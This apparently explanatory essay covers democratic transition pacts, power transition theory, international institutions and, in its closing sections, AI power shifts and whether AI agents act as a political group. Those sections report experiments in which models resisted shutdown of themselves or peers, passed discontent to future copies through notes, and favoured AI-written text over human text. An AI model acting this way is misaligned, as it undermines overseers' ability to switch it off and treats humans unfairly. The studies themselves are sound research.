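Poland's communist government and the trade union Solidarity finished two months of Round Table talks in April 1989. The agreement legalized Solidarity again and reserved 65 percent of the seats in the lower house, the Sejm, for the communists and their allies for one election. It also created a Senate, whose seats would be freely contested. The two chambers would together choose a president with wide powers, and both sides expected him to be the party leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski.

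In June, Solidarity won every Sejm seat it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Many leading communists stood unopposed on a national list but failed to get the required 50 percent, which left 33 of the reserved seats empty. The agreement had no rule for this. Solidarity could have insisted on the result, but it let the government change the law between rounds so that the communists and their allies could fill the seats. The party still controlled the army and police, and Soviet troops were in the country. In July, parliament elected Jaruzelski by a single vote.

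A few weeks later, two small parties that had always voted with the communists changed sides, and Solidarity's Tadeusz Mazowiecki became prime minister. Nobody had broken the agreement. It reserved 65 percent of the seats for the communists' coalition but only 38 percent for their own party, and their allies stayed loyal only while the party looked strong. The Soviet Union did not intervene. In 1990 Jaruzelski agreed to leave office before his term ended, the Sejm cut its term short, and Poland held a fully free parliamentary election in 1991.

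### Zimbabwe: promises with an end date

Rhodesia's white minority government faced a guerrilla war and international sanctions when Britain chaired peace talks at Lancaster House in London. The agreement of December 1979 reserved 20 of the 100 lower-house seats for seven years for whites, who were about 3 percent of the population. For ten years, the state could take under-used farmland for resettlement only if it paid promptly and adequately, and owners could send the money abroad. During these periods, only a unanimous vote of the lower house could change the protected clauses, so one white member could block a change. Britain also promised money for buying land.

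Robert Mugabe's government observed both time limits. It abolished the white seats in 1987, after the seven years had passed. In 1990 it amended the property clause to require only "fair" compensation, and a 1992 law widened its power to take land. Most white farmers still kept their farms for almost another decade. They produced a large share of the country's exports, and the government had little to gain from driving them out while it was politically secure.

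In February 2000, voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the government take farmland without paying for the land itself. War veterans began to occupy white-owned farms, with support from the ruling party, which now faced a serious opposition. The Supreme Court ordered the police to remove the occupiers, but the police did not. The chief justice left office early under government pressure in 2001. Within a few years most white farmers had lost their land. In 2005 a constitutional amendment barred owners from challenging the seizures in court.

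The farmers' wealth protected them while the government wanted their exports. Once the government needed land to reward its supporters, their wealth made them a target, and they had neither the votes nor the soldiers to resist.

### South Africa: a property clause that the majority kept

The apartheid government and the African National Congress (ANC) agreed on an interim constitution in 1993. It gave every party with at least 5 percent of the seats a place in the cabinet until 1999, and it protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement. It also gave minority groups a veto in local government over policies that affected them (Albertus and Menaldo 2014, *Dealing with Dictators*). An elected assembly would write the final constitution, but the text had to satisfy 34 agreed principles, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did. The court sent the first version back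 in 1996 and approved a revised one later that year.

The National Party, which had governed South Africa under apartheid, left the cabinet in 1996, three years before its guarantee of cabinet seats ran out. It had little influence there because the ANC had won over 60 percent of the vote.

The property clause lasted much longer. After the 2004 election the ANC held more than two-thirds of the National Assembly, enough to pass an amendment there, but it did not change the clause. When it tried in 2021 to amend the clause to allow expropriation without compensation, it won 204 of the 267 votes it needed. A law that the president signed in January 2025 allows expropriation without compensation in limited cases, under the existing clause.

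Albertus and Menaldo use South Africa as their opening example of a pact that preserved inequality. They put the country's Gini index, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 100, above 63, higher than at the end of apartheid. They also cite work by Robert Inman and Daniel Rubinfeld on the power of provinces. Because provinces deliver services to poor residents, a province controlled by the old elite, such as the Western Cape, can threaten to deliver those services badly if the national government taxes the rich too heavily.

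The opening of skilled jobs after apartheid also widened gaps among Black South Africans, so the pact is not the only possible cause of this inequality. A theory of vetoes also cannot explain why the ANC chose not to use its large majority in 2004. By then, the settlement had created new beneficiaries. Daily Maverick notes that Cyril Ramaphosa, one of the constitution's main negotiators, became one of the country's richer men and later its president.

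### What happened to each guarantee

| Country | Expired on schedule | Amended by agreement | Overridden | Still in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | Pinochet's army command (1998) | Appointed senators and the commanders' job security (2005); electoral system (2015) | Amnesty, by judges from the late 1990s | Property clause |
| South Africa | Right to cabinet seats (1999, though the National Party left in 1996) | Interim constitution, replaced in 1996 under the agreed principles | None of those above | Property clause, in revised form |
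| Poland | None | Jaruzelski's presidency (1990); reserved Sejm seats (1991) | None | None |
| Zimbabwe | White seats (1987); special protection of property (1990) | None | Remaining rights to land and compensation, from 2000 | None |

Chile's dictatorship granted itself an amnesty, whereas Spain's elected parliament passed one in October 1977, two years after the dictator Francisco Franco died. The Spanish left had campaigned for the law because it freed the regime's political prisoners, but it also protected Franco's officials. Spanish courts have continued to apply it to crimes of the dictatorship, long after any serious risk of a coup had passed. Fewer politicians had a reason to attack the law because the opposition had also gained from it.

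### Constitutions inherited from authoritarian rulers

Albertus and Menaldo tested the effect of such bargains in many more countries. They count a democracy as "elite-biased" if it operates under a constitution that a dictatorship adopted. They exclude constitutions adopted in the first year of democracy, even if the old rulers helped write them. By this measure, 80 of 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006 began with an inherited constitution.

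The count depends heavily on the coding. In their 2014 article, Albertus and Menaldo found inherited constitutions in only 54 of 113 transitions since 1875. Their book includes nine more transitions but 26 more inherited constitutions, so some cases must have changed category. Spain and Poland, for example, are coded as having democratic constitutions in the article and inherited ones in the book.

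The list of biased features is also broad. It includes proportional representation and second chambers, which many countries adopt for other reasons. A ban on retroactive punishment counts too, although it does not protect a general who ordered murders, because murder was already a crime.

Democracies later replaced 26 of the 80 inherited constitutions. Albertus and Menaldo find only 12 major amendments that favoured ordinary citizens, usually after the most powerful figures of the old regime had died. Another 36 constitutions went unamended under democracy. That does not always mean that the bargain held, because some of these democracies were short-lived. The 36 include cases from Argentina's transition of 1963 and Nigeria's of 1979, and soldiers overthrew the new government in each country within five years.

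Democracies with inherited constitutions had governments that were smaller than those of other democracies by 1.8 percent of GDP. They spent 0.5 percent of GDP less on education, health and housing, and raised 0.6 percent of GDP less from taxes on income, profits and capital gains. The average country in the data spent about 6 percent of GDP on those services, so the spending difference is noticeable but not enormous.

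In an earlier paper covering 1972 to 2008, Albertus and Menaldo (2013) concluded that democracy goes with more redistribution only if elites were weak during the transition. The book's figures support only part of this. Democracies with their own constitutions spent and taxed more than those with inherited ones, but their social spending and income taxes were not clearly higher than those of dictatorships.

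Former rulers fared better under inherited constitutions. In the 2014 article, new democracies exiled, imprisoned or killed the last ruler in 5 of 54 transitions with an inherited constitution (9 percent), compared with 14 of the other 59 (24 percent). The book also finds that rulers lived longer after leaving office if the new democracy inherited its constitution. It reports the difference as 5.1 percent, but its estimate of 0.512 on a logarithmic scale implies roughly two-thirds longer.

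The records of punishment cover only the first year after a ruler leaves office, so Pinochet counts as unpunished, although he later spent more than a year under arrest in Britain. So does Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, whom a court sentenced to death in 1996, eight years after he stepped down. An appeal court reduced the sentence to life imprisonment, and he received a pardon in 1997. The data link an inherited constitution to a ruler's safety in the first year, before the old regime's force has had much time to fade. They are much weaker evidence on whether guarantees outlast that force.

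### Paper guarantees and the power to enforce them

Rulers who can impose a constitution are also likely to have loyal soldiers, allied parties and money, any of which might protect them even without the constitution. Albertus and Menaldo try to separate these influences using the strength of the state and of the legislature before the transition as instruments. But a strong state could protect a former ruler directly, for example if police refuse to arrest him. Tanaka offers another explanation in *Retirement Planning for Dictators*, that holding competitive elections improves how autocrats are treated later.

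The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in 1999 that pacts explain little because nobody can enforce them after democratization. Albertus and Menaldo reply that constitutions can be self-enforcing. Opponents of a clause may not agree on a replacement. A government that ignores one part of the constitution makes people doubt its respect for the rest. The army and its allies can also use the text to identify which acts they should resist together, as in Weingast's account of law as a signal.

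*A Theory of Elite-Initiated Democratization, Illustrated With the Case of Myanmar* (Fearon and Francois, 2026) models transitions from above as power-sharing arrangements in which the old elite keeps de facto control, because vetoes on paper are not enough to protect it. Myanmar's army could veto constitutional amendments but still seized power in February 2021, after the National League for Democracy, the civilian party that had governed since 2016, won a second landslide. The army would not have needed to risk a coup if the veto had been enough to protect its interests.

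Keeping the capacity for violence can also endanger a former leader. Debs (2010) models a leader who cannot commit to never using that capacity again. The greater it is, the more likely his successors are to eliminate him once he loses power. A retired general may therefore be safer if his army can protect him but he can no longer command it.

The four cases do not fully support either side of this dispute. Poland's communists quickly lost their guarantees once Soviet support and their allies' loyalty disappeared, and Zimbabwe's courts could not protect farmers from a government that controlled the police. These cases support Fearon and Francois. But Chile's appointed senators outlasted Pinochet's command by seven years, because the rules gave his civilian allies enough seats to defend them. South Africa's property clause outlasted white control of the government by decades, partly because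 the ANC did not want to frighten investors and partly because leaders now owned property themselves. In both countries the guarantee survived because it served people with influence, including some who gained that influence after the guarantee was written.

### The transitions that are missing

All these countries reached an agreement, so studying them cannot show how often guarantees persuade rulers to leave. It leaves out rulers like Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom rebels killed in 2011 after he rejected calls to step down and accept asylum. Albertus and Menaldo argue that his refusal was rational, because his enemies could not credibly promise to leave him alone.

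The larger data set has a similar gap, because it includes only countries that became democracies and in which power has passed from one party to another at an election. The second condition excludes South Africa, where an old elite's property has been most secure after a settlement. Zimbabwe, where the old elite lost nearly all its property, is also missing.

Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined every democratization since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice can help explain at most about a third of them. In the others, he argues, democracy came about because rulers made mistakes while trying to prevent it. Pinochet called a vote he expected to win, and Poland's communists agreed to an election without foreseeing how badly they would lose. Both had guarantees in place when they lost, but they had chosen those guarantees without realizing how weak their own position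 was about to become.

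## Rising states and the rewriting of international rules

Spanish and South African courts could apply the guarantees their countries had inherited, but no higher court or government can make the United States or China keep a treaty. Formal rules should therefore be most likely to follow de facto power in relations between states.

The best-known theory of how rising states affect the international order is power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in *World Politics* (1958). He argued that the strongest state builds an international order that suits it. A power transition occurs when a rising state overtakes the dominant one in material capability. In Organski's view, war is most likely when a challenger that dislikes the existing order has nearly caught up.

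### Why latecomers want different rules

Organski and Kugler (1980) explain in *The War Ledger* that the dissatisfied powers are usually those that grew strong after others had divided the benefits. The dominant state and its supporters rarely offer a newcomer more than a small part of what they receive. The newcomer expects to keep growing, so it sees little reason to accept a permanent minor place.

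Power transition theory holds that rough equality between states is dangerous and that the attacker is usually the weaker side. This contradicts the older idea of a balance of power, in which equal strength keeps the peace and the stronger side is the likely attacker. Equality might be dangerous partly because nobody can measure power precisely, as Moul argues in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*. When two states are close in power, each can believe that it would win.

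Organski and Kugler also hold that power comes mainly from development at home. A country's strength depends on its population, its productivity and its government's ability to raise money and soldiers. Rivals therefore can't easily offset a rising state's gains by changing their alliances.

It is less clear who starts the war, and when. Organski wrote in 1958 that the challenger attacks before it has overtaken the dominant state, but in 1980 he and Kugler concluded that it attacks afterwards. In *Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues 2020), a debate about Steve Chan's book *Thucydides's Trap?*, the political scientist Jack Levy notes that a challenger would do better to wait while it is still weaker. The declining state has more reason to strike early, as in Powell's models.

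### Measuring power and dissatisfaction

Organski and Kugler measured power by gross national product. Many later researchers have used the Composite Index of National Capability. *The Balance of Power and War* explains that this index averages a state's shares of the world's military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy use, population and urban population. The Carnegie Endowment's *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026) warns that any such measure is difficult to construct because power has many dimensions.

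Whether a power transition has happened can depend on how power is measured. Researchers usually define parity as the point where the challenger has 80 percent of the dominant state's power. On the composite index, which gives heavy weight to people and steel, China had passed the United States by the end of the 1990s. Its economy is also larger after adjusting for China's lower prices. At market exchange rates, however, China's economy fell from about three-quarters of the size of the American economy in 2021 to under two-thirds in 2025, well short of parity. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, built a broader measure and projected it under 29 scenarios. China passes the United States before 2060 in 26 of them, most often in the early 2040s.

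Dissatisfaction is even harder to measure. Researchers have inferred it from how closely a state's alliances resemble those of the dominant state, and from what it costs to borrow money. *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War* (Greve and Levy 2017) reviews such measures critically, and Levy reports that none is generally accepted. A state that expects a war may look for new allies first, so a difference in alliances can be a sign of the coming conflict rather than a separate cause. Susan Sample (2018) used territorial disputes between the two states, which Levy considers more promising, but a territorial dispute is already a conflict.

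Germany in the 1920s shows how easily power transition theory becomes circular. It had reached parity with the dominant power but did not go to war. As Rauch (2016) notes in *Power Transition Theory and the Peculiar Case of Weimarian Germany*, the theory's explanation is that Germany was satisfied with the international order. But the Treaty of Versailles had taken about a tenth of its people and limited its army to 100,000 men, and every German government of the decade wanted to revise it. If the only evidence that Germany was satisfied is that it didn't fight, no peaceful transition could count against the theory.

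### The original test and later ones

Organski and Kugler examined pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1975, in periods of roughly twenty years. Their main result concerns the 20 cases in which they considered both states contenders for dominance.

| Power within the pair | Cases without war | Cases with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Equal, with no overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Equal, with one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

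All five cases of war in the study involved an overtaking, although half of the overtakings were peaceful. If the five cases of war had been distributed at random among the 20 cases, all five would have involved an overtaking only 1.6 percent of the time. But the cases were not independent, because the five came from only four wars: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars.

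These wars were also probably not fought over the international order. Levy agrees with Chan that no state in the first two wars was challenging Britain's position in the world. In 1914 Germany was more concerned with Russia's growing strength than with overtaking Britain.

This problem persists because great-power wars are rare. *Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) counts 119 wars involving a great power between 1495 and 1975, only 64 of which had a major power on each side. Houweling and Siccama had earlier found that transitions predicted war among all the major powers, a stronger result than Organski and Kugler's. *Testing Power-Transition Theory Using Alternative Measures of National Capabilities* (De Soysa, Oneal and Park, 1997) repeated that earlier analysis with the composite index and with GDP, and varied the list of major powers. It found substantial support for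 the theory, but how strong that support was depended on the measure of power and the cases included.

Other researchers have included weaker states. Across all pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, militarised disputes are more common when one state overtakes the other, even if neither is powerful. This is further evidence that overtaking is linked to conflict, but it weakens the theory's explanation of the link, because small states don't write the rules of the international order. A shift in power may be dangerous for the reasons in Powell's model, whatever the two states think of those rules.

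Lebow and Valentino (2009), in *Lost in transition*, reject most of power transition theory. They find that transitions are very rare, seldom result from different rates of economic growth and have mostly been peaceful. They also argue that wars produce transitions more often than transitions produce wars, the reverse of the usual account. Washington Monthly (2016) makes the same argument from Lebow's data on 94 wars since 1648. Lebow and Valentino add that rising and dominant powers have rarely fought mainly to change or defend the international order.

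In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) thought some additions to the theory, such as Douglas Lemke's model of regional hierarchies, had made it more productive, while others had mainly protected it from contrary evidence.

### Gilpin's cycle and Ikenberry's reply

Robert Gilpin, in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), offered a more general account of why states rewrite rules. A state tries to change the international system when it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so, and it stops when further change would bring no net gain. The cost of maintaining the resulting order then tends to rise faster than the dominant state's ability to pay for it, because its military commitments grow, its people consume more, and its rivals learn its technology.

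Power shifts between states while international rules stay the same. Gilpin thought that a great war had usually closed the gap between power and rules, after which the winners wrote rules that matched the new distribution of power. This is the loop between power and institutions that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, but on a world scale and with war as the main way of updating the rules. Levy calls Gilpin's book theoretically rich but notes that it never led to a sustained programme of tests.

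A great war may not keep international rules in line with the distribution of power for long. Organski and Kugler found that defeated states recovered within two decades to about where they would have been without the war. Rules that depend on the loser staying weak would soon lose their support, as the limits on Germany did in the 1930s.

G. John Ikenberry argues that the order the United States built after 1945 is different because it was designed to outlast American dominance. In *After Victory* (2001), he explains why a state that has just won a great war might choose to limit itself. Weaker states will resist or form alliances against a victor that uses its power freely. They have more reason to cooperate if the victor accepts rules that bind it too, and those rules may still protect it after it has declined. In 2008 he applied this argument to China and called the Western order "hard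 to overturn and easy to join". A rising state can grow rich through open trade and gain influence inside existing institutions without a war.

### Britain gives way to the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the 1870s, but the two countries did not fight. They had come close to war in 1861, when an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. In 1895 the United States demanded that Britain submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. Britain at first refused, then agreed, though the arbitrators later awarded it most of the territory.

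The rules for a canal across Central America followed the distribution of power more directly. In 1850 Britain and the United States agreed that neither would have exclusive control of such a canal. By 1901 Britain had little hope of holding the Americans to this agreement, and a new treaty let the United States build and run a canal alone.

Power transition theorists say the United States overtook Britain peacefully because it was satisfied with the British-led order. The two countries had similar institutions, and British investors earned good returns in America. But the United States kept high tariffs while Britain favoured free trade, so its satisfaction is not obvious. Levy also mentions Germany, which by the 1890s threatened Britain more than the United States did. Britain may have made concessions to the United States because it needed its own strength to face Germany.

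The United States was also slow to write new rules. It helped to design the League of Nations after the First World War and then refused to join. It didn't lead the creation of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the United Nations until the 1940s, some seventy years after it overtook Britain. By then, Britain depended on American loans. The case supports Gilpin's claim that great wars produce new rules, but it also shows that a state can go decades without using its capability to rewrite them.

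### Votes, seats and a new bank

The institutions founded in the 1940s are old enough for us to see which of their rules have changed as power shifted. The table compares each country's 2024 output at market exchange rates with its share of IMF votes, its share of the UN's regular budget for 2025–2027 and whether it has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council.

| Country | World output | IMF votes | UN budget | Permanent seat |
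|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26% | 16.5% | 22.0% | Yes |
| China | 17% | 6.1% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Germany | 4% | 5.3% | 5.7% | No |
| Japan | 4% | 6.1% | 6.9% | No |
| India | 4% | 2.6% | 1.1% | No |
| United Kingdom | 3% | 4.0% | 4.0% | Yes |
| France | 3% | 4.0% | 3.9% | Yes |
| Russia | 2% | 2.6% | 2.1% | Yes |

Voting shares at the IMF have shifted slowly. In 2010 members agreed to shift more than 6 percent of voting shares toward fast-growing economies, which raised China's share from under 4 percent to about 6 percent. The US Congress took until December 2015 to approve the change. In 2023 members agreed to increase every member's financial contribution by half, which left voting shares unchanged.

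The United States has kept its veto at the International Monetary Fund through every adjustment. The most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 percent can block them. The threshold was once 80 percent, but members raised it in amendments of 1969 and 1978, as the American share fell toward 20 percent. The formal rules changed along with the distribution of power, but in a way that preserved the position of the state that was losing power.

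The Security Council has had the same five permanent seats since 1945, each with a veto. A change to the UN Charter needs the approval of two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. Countries raised the number of temporary seats from six to ten in 1965, after decolonisation had greatly increased the UN's membership, but every permanent member kept its veto. Similarly, the reserved powers in Chile's constitution lasted because those who benefited from them could block their removal.

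Two permanent seats on the UN Security Council have changed hands without any change to the text of the UN Charter, which still names the Republic of China and the Soviet Union. The government of the Republic of China lost the mainland in 1949 but kept China's seat for another 22 years, mainly because of American support. In 1971 the General Assembly gave the seat to the People's Republic. Russia took over the Soviet seat in 1991.

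The Security Council's frozen permanent membership doesn't prove that the Council constrains strong states. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without its authorisation, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 despite being a permanent member. States have less reason to change a rule if they can ignore it when it matters. Japan and Germany, which pay more toward the UN than Britain or France, have long sought permanent seats unsuccessfully, but neither has left the UN.

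*A new bank* gave China the voting power it could not easily get in the old institutions. China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, while the IMF reform was stuck in Congress. The United States urged its allies to stay out, but Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and other European states followed. The bank opened in January 2016 and now has more than 100 members, though not the United States or Japan. China has about 26.5 percent of the votes, and major decisions need 75 percent, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

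The AIIB fits both sides of the argument. China used its new wealth to create an institution in which it has the most power, as Gilpin would expect. But the bank also works much like the World Bank and has co-financed many projects with it, which fits Ikenberry's view that a rising state can gain more by joining the existing order than by overturning it. Other countries were also free to stay out, and if Britain and the rest of Europe had done so, the bank would have had far less influence despite China's money.

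### An established power abandons its own rules

Power transition theory assumes that the dominant state is satisfied with the rules because it wrote them. The United States has shown at the World Trade Organization (WTO) that this assumption can be wrong.

The WTO opened in 1995 with a system for settling disputes that the United States had pushed for. A panel hears each complaint, and the losing country can appeal to a standing Appellate Body, whose rulings are binding unless every member votes to reject them. The United States itself lost important cases, including several on how it calculated duties against unfairly cheap imports. American officials complained that the judges were creating obligations no government had accepted and making it harder to respond to Chinese subsidies.

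Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body need the agreement of every member. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, and the first Trump administration blocked all new appointments from 2017. In December 2019 the number of judges fell below the three needed to hear a case, and the last judge left in 2020. The Biden administration continued the block, and by mid-2025 the United States had refused more than 80 times to accept a proposal from 130 members to fill the seats.

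A country that loses before a World Trade Organization panel can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case over its ban on nickel exports, and the United States did the same in 2023 after losing a case over its steel and aluminium tariffs.

The United States needed no special de jure power to block the appointments, since any member could legally have done so. A small country that tried would probably have faced more pressure than it could withstand. The other members could not force the United States to give way, but more than fifty of them, including the European Union, China, Japan and Britain, have joined a substitute system in which they settle appeals among themselves by arbitration. Countries can therefore keep following rules they find useful after the strongest author of those rules stops supporting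 them, but they cannot use the rules to make that author comply.

The United States, the established power, threatened the order, while China used the system and joined the substitute. Ikenberry's theory explains why a declining power should want to keep institutions that protect it, so American policy is a serious problem for his account. It is less of a problem for Gilpin, who expected dominant states to find their orders increasingly expensive.

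### The dispute over China's aims

Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017) popularized the term "Thucydides's Trap" for the danger of a power transition, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. Allison counted 16 cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. Levy notes that the list mixes contests for regional and global dominance, which may carry different risks.

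Chan argues that the evidence that China wants to overturn the international order is inconclusive, and that the United States under President Trump was the more revisionist of the two. He recommends that the United States reduce its support for Taiwan and accept China's claims in the South and East China Seas. This recommendation depends on his judgement that China is likely to attack only if others push it. If he is wrong, the concessions would strengthen a state that then wants more and leave the United States less able to respond.

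China's conduct supports both readings. It rejected a 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea, made under a treaty that China had ratified but the United States had not. In September 2025 it said it would stop seeking new special treatment as a developing country in WTO negotiations, and launched a "Global Governance Initiative" that promised to support the UN and give developing countries more say. In January 2026, by contrast, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations.

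Levy distinguishes dissatisfaction from revisionism, since a state can dislike an order and still decide that changing it by force would be too risky. China may also want to dominate its region without replacing the rules for the whole world. Its conduct so far isn't conclusive evidence of what it would do with more power, because a state that planned to rewrite the rules later would have good reason to behave cautiously now.

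### AI and sudden shifts between states

The transitions in these studies took decades because they came from growth in population and production. Advanced AI might shift power much faster. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers what might happen if the United States were about to acquire AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work, well ahead of everyone else. Other governments might fear that this would give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning that it could indefinitely get its way on everything that matters. They might then attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war.

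Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may not be technically possible. A state with nuclear weapons can guarantee itself a great deal even if its economy falls far behind, because an attack on it could bring terrible retaliation. AI would threaten that guarantee only if it could find and disable the weapons, stop the missiles or cut off the people who give the orders. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely preventive war is.

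The fear can matter even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding that, after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the private company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

The United States could sincerely promise not to use AI to threaten other countries' survival, but Patell and Guest identify two reasons for rivals to doubt that it would keep the promise. The *power shift problem* is that breaking the promise might bring rewards far greater than any penalty that seems large today, such as a damaged reputation. The *type shift problem* is that the country's intentions could change, because new leaders may take over or the same leaders may want more once they can get it.

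They suggest several ways to make restraint more believable:

- Leaders could make public commitments that would be embarrassing to break.
- Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave.
- The government could change who may use powerful AI and under what procedures.
- Hardware could prevent AI systems from having certain capabilities.

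Measures that remove the ability to threaten others should work better than promises, as in Chadefaux's model, but they are harder to set up and verify.

Partial reassurance may be enough when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would get it if it is possible, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the government's independence. The overall risk to its independence is 10 percent. If the government would go to war at a risk of 8 percent or more, lowering the last figure from 40 to 30 percent would be enough, because it would bring the overall risk down to 7.5 percent.

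AI might also make agreements between rivals easier to enforce. Two states could jointly train a system to monitor a treaty, or even give it control of some weapons, if both trusted it to follow the agreed rules. But each would first have to be sure that the other had not secretly altered the system, and they would also have to verify any tool they used to inspect it.

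## Whether AI agents act as a political group

Rival governments may fear AI because of the state that controls it. A separate fear is that AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as software, accounts or payments) could gain de facto power of their own and use it together. In theories of institutional change, such power usually belongs to a group, such as landowners, merchants or workers. Similar abilities do not make agents a group in this sense, just as being able to drive does not make drivers one.

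### Four tests from theories of class

In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that industry had given workers a common situation and common interests. This made them a class in relation to their employers, but they became a class "for itself" only by organising. Later writers called the earlier stage a class "in itself". In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Marx described French smallholders as stuck at that stage. Millions of families lived in similar conditions, but each worked its own plot and had little contact with the others, so they could not defend their interests in their own name.

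The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the collective action problem can stop people from acting even when they know they have a common interest. He concluded that large groups need either compulsion or rewards that only contributors receive, such as a union's insurance. He thought Marx had overlooked this. The problem would disappear if every worker cared as much about the whole group's wages as about his own.

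These theories suggest four tests for AI agents.

| Test | Result that would count as passing | Result that would count as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared position | Their situation is the same whoever they work for | Their situation depends mainly on their owner |
| Shared interest | They seek the same change across different tasks and prompts, even at a cost | The aim disappears when the task or prompt changes |
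| Awareness | They side with other AI agents over humans in the same situation | They treat both alike |
| Collective action | They bear costs for a common aim that each could leave to others | They cooperate only when it helps their own task |

### Shared position

AI agents have much the same legal position everywhere. They cannot own property, and whoever runs them can copy them, retrain them or switch them off. But they serve rival owners. Human workers also serve rival owners, yet they have formed unions across firms, partly because workers keep their wages and have the same concerns when they change employers. An agent keeps nothing it earns, and its owner's instructions largely determine its aims. Two copies of the same model have opposite aims if one bargains for a buyer and the other for the seller.

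In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026) argues that power struggles inside organisations continue when AI agents are introduced, but that the main source of leverage becomes control over an agent's objective and permissions. He draws on Weber's distinction between the right to give a command and the chance that people will obey it. He has not yet tested the framework.

The opposite view is that AI is a separate centre of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls some advanced systems a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It argues that these systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and direct the flow of information with little human involvement, but it does not claim that they are conscious. This shows that AI has influence, not that AI systems act together. For example, two banks' lending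 systems may affect millions of people without being connected to each other.

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) offers a way to decide between these views case by case. He argues that the people who design or deploy a system hold the power if they effectively control it. The system itself may hold power if its behaviour comes from its own learning and it acts too fast and too widely for them to control. Lazar also distinguishes a group, which has some internal structure such as rules for membership or decisions, from an aggregate, which has none. For example, Meta is a group, while Facebook's users are an aggregate. By this definition, many AI systems could each hold power and still be only an aggregate.

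It is unclear how to count AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The assistant and its copies could count as one agent or as eighteen. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which links each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identity, which picks out lasting agents with coherent goals. A theory of class needs thick identity. If a thousand copies are one agent, they have no free riding to overcome. Agents also differ from people in what their numbers show. A large crowd of poor people can have power that a rich person lacks, but the number of agents partly reflects their owner's wealth, because anyone who can pay for the computing can run a thousand of them.

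AI agents pass this test only in part. The law treats them alike, but their aims and resources depend on whom they serve.

### Shared interest

Avoiding shutdown is the most obvious interest that agents could share, because an agent cannot finish its task once somebody switches it off. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports an experiment in which four models faced decisions about shutdown. When the models evaluated themselves with no other model involved, GPT-4o tried to preserve itself in 1 percent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 2 percent. When the situation included a peer, the rates rose to 43 and 83 percent. Some models, however, complied fully.

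People are also more willing to resist when they are not alone, so the increase could be a sign of solidarity, but it could also be imitation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about exploited workers and about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model may continue such a story when its situation resembles one. Researchers can test whether the model has a stable interest or is role-playing by changing the wording, moving the model to an unrelated task, or making it give something up to pursue the aim. A stable interest should persist through all three changes.

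In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes a test of whether working conditions change the political views that models express. In 3,680 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro played "Worker C", who had to summarise a technical document. A manager quickly accepted the work in half the sessions, and in the other half rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong. The experiment also varied the pay, the manager's manner and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced. Each model then answered a survey of its political attitudes on a scale from 1 to 7.

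After the repetitive work, models were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, but their answers moved only about 2 to 5 percent along the scale. Only Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and labour unions. Marginal Revolution's *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?* (2026) points out that pay and treatment made no big difference. This is hard to explain as self-interest, since workers defending their interests should care about pay at least as much as about tedious revisions.

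Imas accepts that the models are in a sense role-playing, and some of their writing showed that they recognized they were being studied. But role-play can have lasting effects. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future copies of themselves. Copies that read notes written after the repetitive work expressed similar discontent, even though their own work was easy. The experiment measured what models wrote, so it can't show whether any of them would work less or sabotage a task as a result.

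On present evidence, AI agents do not meet the test of shared interest. None of these experiments found an aim that models pursued across unrelated tasks and even when doing so left them worse off. However, the experiments were not designed to rule out such an aim.

### Awareness of one another

In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues asked whether language models prefer text written by other models, and warned that such a preference could lead AI agents to discriminate against humans in general. The 2025 version used 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. A human and five models each described every item, and the same five models then chose between the human's description and a model's. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model, while human judges chose GPT-4's 36 percent of the time.

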